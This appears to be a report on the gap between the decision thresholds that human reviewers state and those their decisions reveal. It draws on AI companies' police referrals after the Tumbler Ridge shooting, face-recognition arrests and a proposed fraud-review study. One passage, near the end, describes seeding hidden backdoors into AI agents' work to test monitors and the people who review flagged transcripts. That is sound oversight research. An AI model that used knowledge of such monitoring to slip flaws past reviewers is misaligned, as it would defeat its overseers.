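| All 13 choices | 74% |

The examples worked only three points better than the instructions. Two choices worked as well as the written instructions, as long as the choices weren't easy. This fits Laidlaw and Russell's result that clear cases reveal little about a person's standard. Instructions written by an AI did almost as well as the choices, so words can evidently convey most of the information. But those instructions were more than six times as long as the ones people wrote, and people apparently found it hard to describe what they wanted.

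Participants differed widely, which the averages don't show. Their choices were the better predictor for 46% of them and their instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. Participants also had to pick one of the two for the AI to use. Among those without a tie, 56% picked the one that predicted better for them, which is not significantly more than chance. Most had picked the one they expected to predict better, but their expectations were inaccurate.

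An organisation might try to avoid the problem by giving an AI both a written standard and examples. Ellis and Huang also tested this. When the two led to different predictions, Claude followed the written standard 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 49%. If a policy sets a 10% threshold and the examples imply 40%, the organisation's actual threshold may therefore depend on which model it uses.

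### Which threshold should count

Ellis and Huang's comparison can't show whether an AI ought to follow a person's choices, because it counts those choices as correct. An AI therefore scores better by copying a careless choice than by following sensible instructions that conflict with it. Ellis and Huang point out that a person's true preferences may be unclear when their statements and choices differ.

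Some people prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The standard theory of rational choice counts this switch as inconsistent, because both chances are a quarter of what they were. In the study, the more often people made such switches, the greater the advantage of examples over instructions. The AI should copy the switches if they reflect something these people care about but can't put into words, but not if they are mistakes.

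The same question arises if an employer wants an AI to take over some decisions from the reviewer who states a threshold of 10% and acts at 40%. One argument for 40% is that it comes from her decisions about actual cases, with all their details, while her 10% may have been a quick answer to an abstract question. Saying 10% has no downside for her and will please a manager who worries about missed threats, but acting at 10% would give her many more bans to defend.

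But a reviewer's decisions also include those she made when she was tired and the flags she never opened, and they may reflect a fear of appeals. In Kentucky, an AI trained to imitate judges' decisions from before the law took effect would have recommended money bail for most low- and moderate-risk defendants. If Albright is right that the judges were cautious partly to protect themselves from blame, the AI would have copied that caution and applied it to every defendant in the state.

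The lottery experiment also differs from reviewing in who bears the consequences. People who gamble with their own bonus are arguably entitled to decide how much risk to take. When a reviewer wrongly bans a user or dismisses a real threat, other people suffer, so her habits are a weaker basis for setting the threshold. Her employer, or a legislature, may be entitled to choose a threshold that differs from both the one she states and the one she uses.

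Copying the revealed threshold would be a clear mistake when it differs from the stated one because of misjudged probabilities. The doctor in the earlier example doubled every risk, so she appeared to act at 10% even though she followed her stated threshold of 20%. An AI with accurate probabilities should use 20%, because setting it to 10% would make her error permanent.

When the cause of a gap between a reviewer's stated and revealed thresholds is unknown, the employer can show her what each threshold would do. In the earlier example of 1,000 evenly spread cases, raising the threshold from 10% to 40% avoids 225 false positives but misses 75 more real problems. If she still wants 10% after seeing those numbers, she has a good reason to distrust her past decisions. If she thinks 225 wrongful bans are too many, 10% was probably never the standard she held.

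## Written thresholds in organisations and what they did

An employer who chooses a threshold still has to find out whether people follow it, often using only the organisation's own records. This section compares written rules with the public record in two settings. At OpenAI and Anthropic, staff decide which flagged users to report to the police. In American police departments, officers decide whom to arrest after face-recognition software suggests a name. Unlike most of the people studied so far, both groups review AI flags, but the public knows about their decisions only through individual cases, totals and news reports.

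### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and six people at a school, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026). OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained why the company had not referred a user to the police (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account, and people then reviewed it for policy violations and possible referral. They found a violation, which met the official threshold for a ban. The case did not meet the higher threshold for a referral because they found no "credible and imminent planning that met our threshold".

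O'Leary doesn't mention any disagreement. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says that about a dozen employees discussed the messages describing gun violence that the user had sent over several days. Some saw signs of a real attack and urged senior managers to contact the police, but the managers decided not to. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) says that leadership overruled the staff by applying a "higher threshold". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April.

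The managers may have wanted more evidence than the staff did, or both groups may have had the same threshold and disagreed about how likely an attack was. Nobody has published a probability estimate from either group, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

They may also have disagreed about the word "imminent", which concerns when an attack will happen, not how likely it is. Suppose a reviewer thought there was a 30% chance of an attack within a year but only a 1% chance within a week. She could have correctly decided that the case didn't meet the rule, and the attack came eight months later. If the reviewers reasoned this way, the staff followed the official threshold and the rule was at fault. The reviewers also had only part of the evidence, because the user had a second account that OpenAI discovered only after the killer's name became public.

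Requiring a manager's approval can raise an organisation's threshold above that of anyone who works there. Suppose the reviewer described earlier, whose decisions fit a threshold of 40% but waver around it, needs the agreement of a manager with the same threshold and the same inconsistency. If the two waver independently, a referral becomes as likely as not only at a probability of 55%. An outsider would then infer a threshold of 55% from the company's referrals, although both people have a threshold of 40%. Adding a third such person raises the company's threshold to 62%. The effect is smaller if they discuss the case first, because they will then tend to waver together.

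### What hindsight adds

One attack is weak evidence of how probable it was beforehand, though knowing about it makes the decision look like an obvious mistake. Suppose a company dismisses 2,000 accounts in a year, each with a one in 1,000 chance of leading to an attack. The chance that at least one does is 86%. If one does, the public will hear about that account and not about the other 1,999.

The company may still have been wrong to dismiss them. If missing a mass shooting is 10,000 times as bad as a needless report, the optimal threshold is about 0.01%, and the company should have reported all 2,000. People may reasonably conclude from the attack that they had underestimated how bad a miss is, but not that the reviewers departed from the rule they had.

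O'Leary says that OpenAI would refer the account if it were discovered today, because the company's criteria no longer require a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. This is good evidence that the official threshold fell, but weak evidence of how far, because the new threshold could be slightly or far below the probability that reviewers would have given this case. The company also made the statement after the attack, and people who know how a case ended can't easily judge it as they would have without knowing.

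O’Leary writes that OpenAI began refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests the work started before the attack. If the looser criteria were already in force by the time of the attack, rechecking the accounts that had narrowly missed the old standard might have found this one. O’Leary mentions no such recheck in the letter.

### How the wording changed

OpenAI's published standard has had several versions. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* describes an early one, under which reviewers could report a person who posed an imminent threat to others. According to The Decoder, a spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal after the shooting that the bar for a referral had been a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm" to other people. The version published on 28 April 2026 requires an imminent and credible risk of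 harm but omits the words "serious physical".

If OpenAI meant to drop those words, the rule is now wider, but the company may just have been summarising. It also writes that its criteria allow for a "potential risk of imminent and credible violence". A risk is already a possibility, so a "potential risk" could mean almost any probability. As with jury instructions, the person applying the rule mostly chooses the threshold. A reviewer who refers users at a 5% chance of violence and another who refers them at 60% could both sincerely say that they follow it.

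The April post is clearer about procedure. Trained staff look at a flagged conversation in context, including the user's behaviour over time. They can find a violation, escalate the case or dismiss it as low risk. A limited number of cases are investigated in more detail by staff who rate the risk using structured criteria and can consult mental health and behavioural experts. Those criteria are probably closer to a usable threshold than anything in the post, but OpenAI hasn't published them. Users can appeal against a ban, but the post describes no equivalent check on flags that reviewers dismiss.

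### Two hundred referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals in the third quarter. Rijo points out that the company gave no baseline. It also didn't say which agencies received the referrals, how many led to arrests or whether the number had risen.

Without this information, almost any threshold could have produced the total. The table shows three hypothetical companies that each make 200 referrals. Their reviewers are equally good at telling real plans from harmless talk (d' = 2).

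| Cases reviewed | Share that are real | Real plans referred | Real plans dismissed | Threshold for referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 194 | 306 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 81 | 19 | 12% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 18 | 82 | 4% |

The first two companies review the same number of cases, so publishing that number wouldn't be enough to tell them apart. An outsider would also need to know how many of the referred cases, and how many of the dismissed ones, concerned real plans. The figure for referred cases would by itself put an upper limit on the typical threshold. If 50 of the 200 referrals had concerned real plans, that threshold could be no higher than about 25%.

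A rise in referrals after the criteria changed wouldn't be strong evidence that reviewers had changed their standard either. O'Leary's letter also commits OpenAI to periodically reassessing the cut-offs of its automated detection systems. If the company lowered those cut-offs, reviewers would receive more cases and probably make more referrals, even if they applied the same standard.

OpenAI said that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports. One concerns a farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information about him to the FBI, which sent it on to the Brazilian government. According to Rijo, the man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag. He was therefore detained around 20 June, so the referral must have come before the quarter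 that OpenAI was counting. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The other report concerns a cyberstalking case in Florida. Neither report shows what usually happens after a referral.

OpenAI publishes fuller figures on requests it receives from the police. In its report for the second half of 2025, OpenAI says it received 75 requests for the content of users' conversations and disclosed data in 62 cases. It also received 10 emergency requests and disclosed data in one. These figures include refusals, but they don't show what threshold OpenAI applied, because it may have refused the other nine emergency requests for poor documentation rather than because the emergency seemed unlikely.

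A large number of reports doesn't indicate a low threshold for reporting. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. The quarterly rate is about 300 times that of the company's referrals over violence. OpenAI may well need less evidence for these reports, but the gap could also arise because such material is more common or easier for a machine to recognise.

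The public usually doesn't learn that reviewers dismissed a flag unless somebody sues. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a California lawsuit by a woman whose stalker used the chatbot. She alleges that OpenAI deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human team reviewed it the next day. The account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was targeting. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI knew that he was dangerous but failed to warn those people. If a court orders OpenAI to release its notes on the review, they might show how likely the reviewers thought an attack was, which can't be learned from published totals.

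OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The reports will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that the company hasn't said which numbers it will publish.

### How low the bar should be

Some OpenAI employees evidently want more referrals. AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that staff warned internally about failures to alert the police when users described violent plans. A Florida case also supports a lower threshold for referral. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an automatically written summary, describes a man who entered a detailed plan to murder his former girlfriend and was arrested after OpenAI told the FBI. Nobody can know whether he would have carried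 it out, but few people would want a company to leave such a plan unreported.

The arguments against a lower bar concern false reports, privacy and police time. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera (in an article republished by the Dominican Republic Post) that current models can't reliably tell a hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm. He said that if the threshold is too low, a novelist working out a murder plot could be wrongly flagged. A human reviewer should catch many such mistakes, but would have to read the novelist's conversations to do so. Jenin Younes, a civil liberties lawyer quoted in the same article, thinks forcing companies to set up surveillance probably goes too far, though she accepts that AI may make mass killings easier to commit. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online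 Harms Act*, recommends that Canada require risk assessments and openness about safety procedures. It cautions against putting reporting first, because of privacy and the rights in Canada's Charter.

How much these objections matter depends on how many extra reports it takes to find one more real plan. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 cases, and the chance of an attack is 0.1% in 9,000 of them, 1% in 900, and 10% in 100.

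| Refer at or above | Referrals | Planned attacks referred | Planned attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 18 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 19 | 9 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 28 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 10% to 1% finds nine more attacks but adds 891 false reports, or 99 for each extra attack found. Lowering it again to 0.1% finds another nine but adds 999 false reports for each. Someone who thinks a missed attack is 500 times as bad as a false report should therefore accept the first change and reject the second.

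This calculation assumes that every report of a real plan prevents the attack. If the police can stop only half of the attacks they hear about, a missed referral does half as much harm on average, and the optimal threshold roughly doubles. A lower threshold could also make the police less effective, because 1,000 reports instead of 100 would leave them less time for each one, including the 100 most serious. The harm of a false report also varies, and could be anything from an awkward visit by an officer to weeks in custody.

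### Anthropic's reports to the police

Anthropic has reported users too. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases. In one, on a Friday in August, a user told the company's chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle, and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told a newspaper that he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him.

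In late September, a woman in Florida wrote that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office. The next night, she wrote that she had a new gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages and a human team reported them. The police arrested her, and she now faces a felony charge. She later said that she uses AI like a diary.

Constantin (2026) explains in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that the Florida law covers written threats of a mass shooting. Prosecutors can charge someone for making a threat whether or not the person planned to carry it out. A researcher who treated an arrest as proof that a report was correct would therefore be wrong to count the Florida case as a success and the San Francisco case as a false positive. The two cases could have looked equally dangerous to the reviewers, and nothing published shows which one, if either, would have ended in violence.

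The San Francisco case is also a poor guide to how Anthropic treats threats against strangers, because the people in danger were its own staff. Brinsa notes that, within days of the messages, guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said an executive would be killed. Reviewers could reasonably have thought such threats more likely to be real than usual, or they could have worried more about missing a real one. According to The American Prospect, the company also tracks worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process", so its staff may know things that a transcript wouldn't show. The police may know less than the staff, because Anthropic cited internal policy and refused to give the San Francisco officers the messages, so they had to judge the danger from the company's description.

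Anthropic's written standard is hard to break. Constantin quotes the privacy policy in force since 10 September, which lets the company share data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or property. The policy permits reports without requiring them, and the harm doesn't have to be imminent. Anthropic would therefore comply if it reported every user with a 1% chance of doing serious harm, or if it reported nobody. OpenAI's promise to notify the police when a risk is imminent and credible is vague, but the company would break it by not reporting such a risk.

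Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies don't explain who makes the decision, how quickly, by what threshold, or what happens to conversations that fall below it. Brinsa also points to *AI Accomplices?*, a November 2026 paper by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. The paper examines what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta publicly disclose about how they handle violent content. Such research can establish whether a company has published a threshold, but finding out whether reviewers act on it would require seeing the cases they decided, including the ones they dismissed.

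### Arrests after a face-recognition match

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's managers wanted more evidence than some of the staff had found. Police officers using face recognition have acted on less evidence than their own rules require. The software compares a picture from a crime scene with a database of photographs and lists the most similar faces. Many departments tell officers to treat a match only as a lead and to find other evidence before they arrest anyone.

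For *Arrested by AI* (2025), a Washington Post investigation, MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer examined the detailed records kept by 23 American police departments. Officers in 15 of these departments had arrested people after an AI match without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against the department's own policy. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". The reporters also counted at least eight people nationwide whom police had wrongly arrested after a match.

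This is much better evidence of a broken rule than anything public about OpenAI, because a reader of the file can see whether the officer had a second piece of evidence. It is weaker evidence about thresholds, because the rule requires a type of evidence rather than a level of certainty. An officer who believes that a match is 100% reliable could break the rule and still have a threshold of 95%. That officer would be wrong about the probability, and demanding greater certainty before an arrest wouldn't correct the mistake.

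The figures also don't show how common the practice is. The investigation found at least one such arrest in each of the 15 departments, but the rate could be one arrest per thousand searches or one per ten. Departments that keep detailed records may be more careful than the rest. Wrongful arrests become known mainly when somebody clears the suspect, so the eight known cases are a minimum.

Requiring more evidence helps little unless the new evidence is independent of the match. Officers have often shown a witness a set of photographs that includes the person the software picked. Suppose there is a 50% chance that this person is guilty. A witness might pick a guilty suspect 70% of the time and an innocent one 40% of the time, because the software chose the innocent suspect for looking like the culprit. The witness's choice would raise the probability of guilt only to 64%. If the police instead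 found the suspect's phone at the scene, which would happen for 60% of guilty suspects and 1% of innocent ones, the probability would rise to 98%.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for stealing watches after a false face recognition match. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on video had picked his photograph from a set. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, the department agreed not to arrest anyone on the basis of a match alone, or of a photo line-up that directly follows one. It also agreed to audit the cases since 2017 in which officers used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. The audit can find warrants that lacked independent evidence, but the files will rarely show how sure the officers were.

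## Study designs that expose a gap

To measure a threshold gap, a team has to ask reviewers while they are still working, because old case files aren't enough. The study described here combines parts that researchers have tried separately, mostly on physicians, airport screeners, volunteers and language models. Its reviewers decide whether to suspend accounts that a classifier has flagged for payment fraud. Fraud suits the study because a bank can often confirm later whether it happened. All the numbers in the worked example are invented.

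### What reviewers need to know

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if they gave the participant enough information to work out the best one. The participant must know the possible actions, what might be true, how the researchers will score each combination of the two, and enough about the base rate and the evidence to work out a probability. Of 39 studies that claimed to find biased behaviour in AI-assisted decisions, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition.

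One example is a study in which people book flights with help from an AI that predicts delays. The researchers tell participants that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how many flights are late. Participants who follow wrong predictions may trust the AI too much, or they may have made a reasonable guess about delays that happened to be wrong.

A study can measure a threshold gap without knowing the optimal threshold, because it compares the threshold a reviewer states with the one her decisions imply. It doesn't even have to tell her how bad a wrongful suspension is, provided she has the same harm in mind throughout. But if the instructions don't say what a suspension does, she may imagine a one-day suspension when she states her threshold and a permanent one when she decides. The team should therefore specify this, along with what counts as fraud and how many of the study's cases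 are fraudulent. Otherwise she may assume that fraud is as rare as in her usual queue. If the team also wants to call her threshold wrong, it has to tell her how bad each kind of error is and judge her by the same values.

### The protocol

1. **Ask for the stated threshold in two ways.** One question is how probable fraud must be before she would suspend an account. The other is how many wrongful suspensions would be as bad as one missed fraud.
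2. **Choose cases of known truth.** The team takes 120 past flags and groups them by how often accounts with similar evidence turned out to be fraudulent. It spreads the cases evenly from 10% to 70%, then adds 12 unmistakable frauds.
3. **Collect decisions and probabilities on separate days.** In one session, each reviewer decides a random half of the cases and rates the probability of fraud in the rest. Two weeks later, she does the reverse.
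4. **Fit two curves for each reviewer.** One relates her decisions to the known probability of fraud, and the other relates her ratings to it. The team finds the known probability at which she is equally likely to suspend or dismiss, then reads off her average rating for such cases. That rating is her revealed threshold.
5. **Ask both threshold questions again.** The team reports a gap for each question, using the answers from before and after.

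*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives a way to check the answers from the opening step. It converts one threshold into several equivalent choices. For a threshold of 10%, for example, intervening costs 100 for certain and averts a loss of 1,000 if the problem is real. A reviewer who says 10% but would refuse to pay 100 to avert a 20% chance of losing 1,000 has probably not settled on 10%. The paper tests language models and elicits their probabilities separately, without mentioning actions or payoffs. The rating screen for reviewers should also omit actions and payoffs.

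The known truth must come from something other than a reviewer's opinion. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), people labelled posts as hateful or not, and their agreement was only 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A study that used such labels as the truth would partly measure whether a reviewer agrees with the labellers.

Asking for both answers is worthwhile because researchers can't reliably infer one from the other. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-examines an experiment on AI-assisted risk prediction in which no fixed rule connected people's probability estimates to their yes-or-no decisions. Collecting the answers on separate days stops a reviewer from adjusting one to fit the other, but she may see a case differently the second time. This inconsistency matters less here than in the usual method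 because the team never uses a single rating to predict a single decision, so random variation in the ratings mostly averages out.

### How many cases and reviewers

The reviewer from earlier sections states a threshold of 10% but acts at 40%. The table gives the standard error of her switching point, in percentage points, after 120 decisions with the same amount of wavering as before. The last column shows the result if her threshold is really 15%.

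| Known probability of the cases | Standard error, threshold 40% | Standard error, threshold 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100% | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| 10–70% | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| 25–55% | 3.1 | 11 |
| 0–10% | 59 | 11 |

The weak flags in the bottom row are useless for finding a threshold of 40%, because the reviewer dismisses nearly all of them. Bunching the cases around 40% gives the best result if the team guessed her threshold correctly, but a poor one if it is 15%. Spreading the cases from 10% to 70% is a reasonable compromise.

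The more firmly the reviewer applies her threshold, the less information a case far from it provides. For this reviewer, a case at 90% provides less than a fifth as much information about the threshold as one at 40%. If she were much firmer, with a β of 20 instead of 6, the case at 90% would provide about one five-thousandth as much, because she would almost certainly act on it.

The gap is less certain than the switching point. If her ratings scatter by 15 points around their average, the standard error of her revealed threshold is about 3.7 points. If her stated threshold would also vary by 6 points from week to week, the standard error of the gap is 7.0, and the 95% interval for a gap of 30 points runs from 16 to 44. Doubling the number of cases lowers the gap's standard error only to 6.5, since most of the uncertainty comes from the stated threshold. Asking for her threshold on two days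 before the study lowers the standard error to 5.6 and takes a minute.

A team that mainly wants to estimate the average gap gains more from adding reviewers than from adding cases. With 40 reviewers whose true gaps have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average has a standard error of 2.6 points. Doubling the number of reviewers reduces that to 1.9, while doubling the number of cases leaves it at 2.6.

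Each reviewer looks at 132 cases twice. Platform moderators handle roughly 75 to 100 items an hour, according to figures in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, so this would take about three hours. Complicated cases take much longer. Emergency physicians spent 2.6 minutes on each injured patient in a simulation reported in *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* (Mohan, Switzer and colleagues, 2026). At that pace, each reviewer would need more than eleven hours to look at all 132 cases twice.

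Using very few cases saves time but can make individual results impossible to calculate. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, researchers couldn't calculate d' and the criterion for each volunteer because the formulas fail when someone makes no errors of one kind. Mohan and colleagues avoided this problem by counting a perfect score as half an error, but with only 13 severely injured patients per physician, that adjustment can noticeably affect the result. Hullman and colleagues recommend simulating a study before running it. Here, the team could simulate reviewers with known gaps and check whether its analysis recovers them.

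### Telling threshold, belief and effort apart

Suppose three reviewers, Ana, Ben and Carla, all state a threshold of 10%.

| Reviewer | Known probability at which she or he suspends half the time | Average rating of those cases | Unmistakable frauds dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 40% | 3% |
| Ben | 40% | 10% | 3% |
| Carla | 67% | 67% | 42% |

Ana's stated and revealed thresholds differ by 30 points. Ben's are the same, because he suspends accounts when he thinks fraud is 10% likely, as he said he would. But he badly underestimates how likely fraud is, so he would benefit from training in reading the evidence but not from being told to be less strict.

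Carla looks the strictest, but she has the same threshold as Ana and, like the overloaded reviewer described earlier, dismisses 40% of cases without opening them. The team can detect this from the 12 unmistakable frauds, although these hardly help to locate a threshold. Ana would dismiss none or one of them, and Carla about five. If the team fits a curve that levels off at 60% instead of 100%, it recovers Carla's threshold of 40% for the cases she reads.

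Hullman and colleagues sort the reasons for poor decisions in a similar way. A person may start from the wrong base rate, misread the evidence or combine the two badly, and each of these errors affects her probability. She may also choose the wrong action for the probability she has, and they count lapses of attention, such as Carla's, as errors of this kind. They also warn that a participant may have misunderstood the task, which a few practice cases with questions about the rules should reveal.

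The team can test its conclusions by giving reviewers the probability. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) does this with language models, which decide whether a patient has a condition after seeing either the reference probability or their own earlier estimate. If Ben saw the true probability of fraud and believed it, he should start suspending accounts at 10%, while Ana should still wait until 40%. The team could also show Ana her own earlier ratings. If her decisions changed, she probably hadn't been basing them on those ratings.

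### Changing one condition at a time

Once the basic study works, the team can vary one condition and keep the rest the same.

| Condition | Example | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| AI flag | Shown or hidden | Whether a flag changes the reviewer's ratings or her threshold |
| Base rate | 40% or 10% of cases are real | Whether she adjusts how much evidence she requires |
| Error costs | Suspension lasts 1 day or 30 | Whether her stated and revealed thresholds both rise |
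| Workload | 40 or 100 cases an hour | Whether she starts to skim or skip |
| Numerical rule | "Suspend at 10%" given or withheld | Whether the number changes her threshold or only her ratings |

Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, compared how people who review AI output at work judge it with flags shown and with flags hidden. At their company, which generates video advertisements, AI judges flag possible defects and staff accept or reject each flag. One reviewer saw the same 60 advertisements first with flags and then, two weeks later, without them. The reviewer marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes with flags and 19% without.

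The flags may have helped the reviewer find real defects they had missed, or the reviewer may have accepted weaker evidence because a flag was there. Accepting a flag also took only one click. Agarwaal and colleagues had no independent labels for these advertisements, so they couldn't tell how many of the extra marks were correct. On other scenes, which people had labelled without seeing any flags, 46% of the product judge's flags were correct.

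The reviewer's effort also differed between the two conditions. With flags hidden, the reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements and 12% in the last 20, while the median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With flags shown, the share marked stayed roughly steady. The reviewer always saw the flagged version first, so practice and boredom may have contributed to the difference. Using scenes with known correct answers, collecting probability ratings and randomizing the order would resolve much of this, but one reviewer would still be too few.

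The way a team randomises flags can change how people respond to them. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that experiments usually show an algorithm's advice in a random half of each person's cases. A judge who sees a risk score only half the time may ignore it to stay consistent, but rely on it once it appears in every case.

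Suppose that when a judge disagrees with advice, she follows it 50% of the time if she sees advice in half her cases, and 70% of the time if she sees it in all of them. In 20% of cases, the advice is to detain somebody she would have released. Among the cases where she sees advice, it therefore raises detentions by 10 percentage points if she sees it in half her cases and by 14 points if she always sees it. An experiment that showed her advice in a random half of her cases would underestimate its effect in normal use, where she always sees it.

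The same experiment will instead overestimate the effect if judges have a limited capacity to act on high-risk warnings, because they will respond less when they see more of them. Raji and Liu also model judges who lose trust as they see the algorithm make mistakes. They simulated these behaviours with data from the Dane County bail experiment. Changing only how much advice each simulated judge saw altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for one group of defendants, and hardly at all for another. The simulation assumes, rather than shows, that judges behave this way. Still, a team could guard against the problem by giving some reviewers flags in every case, others in half and others in none, though this takes more reviewers than randomising by case.

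A team that varies the base rate also needs to be careful with feedback. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. They confirmed that people become less willing to report a target when targets are rare, and found that this shift was about 1.0 standard deviations larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Small studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true shift may be smaller. Reviewers of AI flags seldom get immediate feedback, so a study that gave it to them would probably exaggerate how much a low base rate changes their decisions.

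People also differ widely in how they respond to the same instruction about errors. In *Boosts in brain signal variability track liberal shifts in decision bias*, participants were told to catch as many targets as possible in one condition and to avoid false alarms in the other. The average criterion was −0.13 under the first instruction and 0.73 under the second, but individual shifts ranged from 0.23 to 1.54. Each reviewer should therefore work under both instructions, or differences between people will obscure the instructions' effect.

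*Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* (Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues, 2019) provides a model for the numerical rule. Five radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, 20 of them abnormal, under different targets for the share of women to recall, so the cases did not differ between targets. However, a target share is not a decision threshold, because a radiologist with healthier patients has to lower her threshold to recall the same share.

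### Measuring reviewers at work

A threshold measured in a study may not be the one people use at work. Mohan and colleagues compared how 38 emergency physicians decided whether to transfer injured patients to a specialist trauma centre, both in a simulation and with real patients over about three years. The physicians were fairly consistent within the simulation, but their thresholds there correlated at only 0.22 with their thresholds in practice. The 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 0.51, so a moderate relationship is possible. Sensitivity correlated more strongly, at 0.46, but only among physicians who saw at least ten severely injured patients a year.

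**Seeded test cases.** The team can slip cases with known answers into the normal queue. Airports do this with software that projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these weapons. At many airports, screeners who catch too few must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

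A hit rate alone doesn't give a threshold, so the team also needs harmless lookalikes and evidence of varying strength. The projected images can also be unrealistic. Professional screeners rated 34% of them as showing a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying where no terrorist would hide it. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) call on AI companies to seed flaws, such as code with a hidden backdoor, into the work of their own AI agents. Researchers have tested automated monitors this way, but no company has published such a test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Pistillo and colleagues warn that tests with seeded flaws probably overstate how much reviewers catch, since people behave differently when they suspect a test.

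The test would also be slow because people review so few transcripts. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50. If one review in ten were a seeded case, collecting 120 decisions from the whole team would take 24 weeks.

Seeding real problems also raises the base rate. If 1% of cases in a queue are real problems and the team makes one case in 20 a seeded problem, that share rises to about 6%. Reviewers who noticed would be right to act on evidence about a sixth as strong, so the test would change the behaviour it was meant to measure. Adding harmless test cases in proportion would avoid this, but reviewers would spend much more time on tests. The team must intercept any report of a seeded threat before it reaches the police, and should tell staff that tests happen without saying which cases are tests.

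The UK's data protection regulator, in ICO's *Human review*, suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) expects checks under the EU's AI Act to range from simple checklists to studies of whether overseers catch errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends tracking over time how many seeded faults reviewers catch, and having reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation.

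**Random audits of dismissed flags.** Suppose reviewers dismiss 10,000 flags, and an auditor re-examines a random 500 and finds five real problems. The best estimate is that reviewers missed 100, with a 95% interval from about 32 to 233. An audit like this estimates how many real problems reviewers dismiss, but it only puts a rough lower limit on their threshold. To learn more, the auditor should examine a larger share of the borderline dismissals and correct for that oversampling when estimating totals.

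The auditor shouldn't know what the reviewer decided, and needs better information than the reviewer had, such as what the account did afterwards. Otherwise the audit only compares two opinions. Auditing private conversations means that another person reads the messages of people a reviewer has already cleared. An organisation that finds a real threat this way will have to act on it, even if it ran the audit only to collect statistics.

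**Random assignment** of flags ensures that differences between reviewers don't come from systematic differences in their cases. With 400 flags each, a reviewer's rate of acting has a standard error of about 2 points when that rate is near 20%. Miss rates are much harder to estimate. If 2% of flags are real, each reviewer gets about eight real problems, and a miss rate of 30% has a standard error of 16 points. An organisation could therefore see which reviewers act more often long before it could tell whether they have a lower threshold or less skill.

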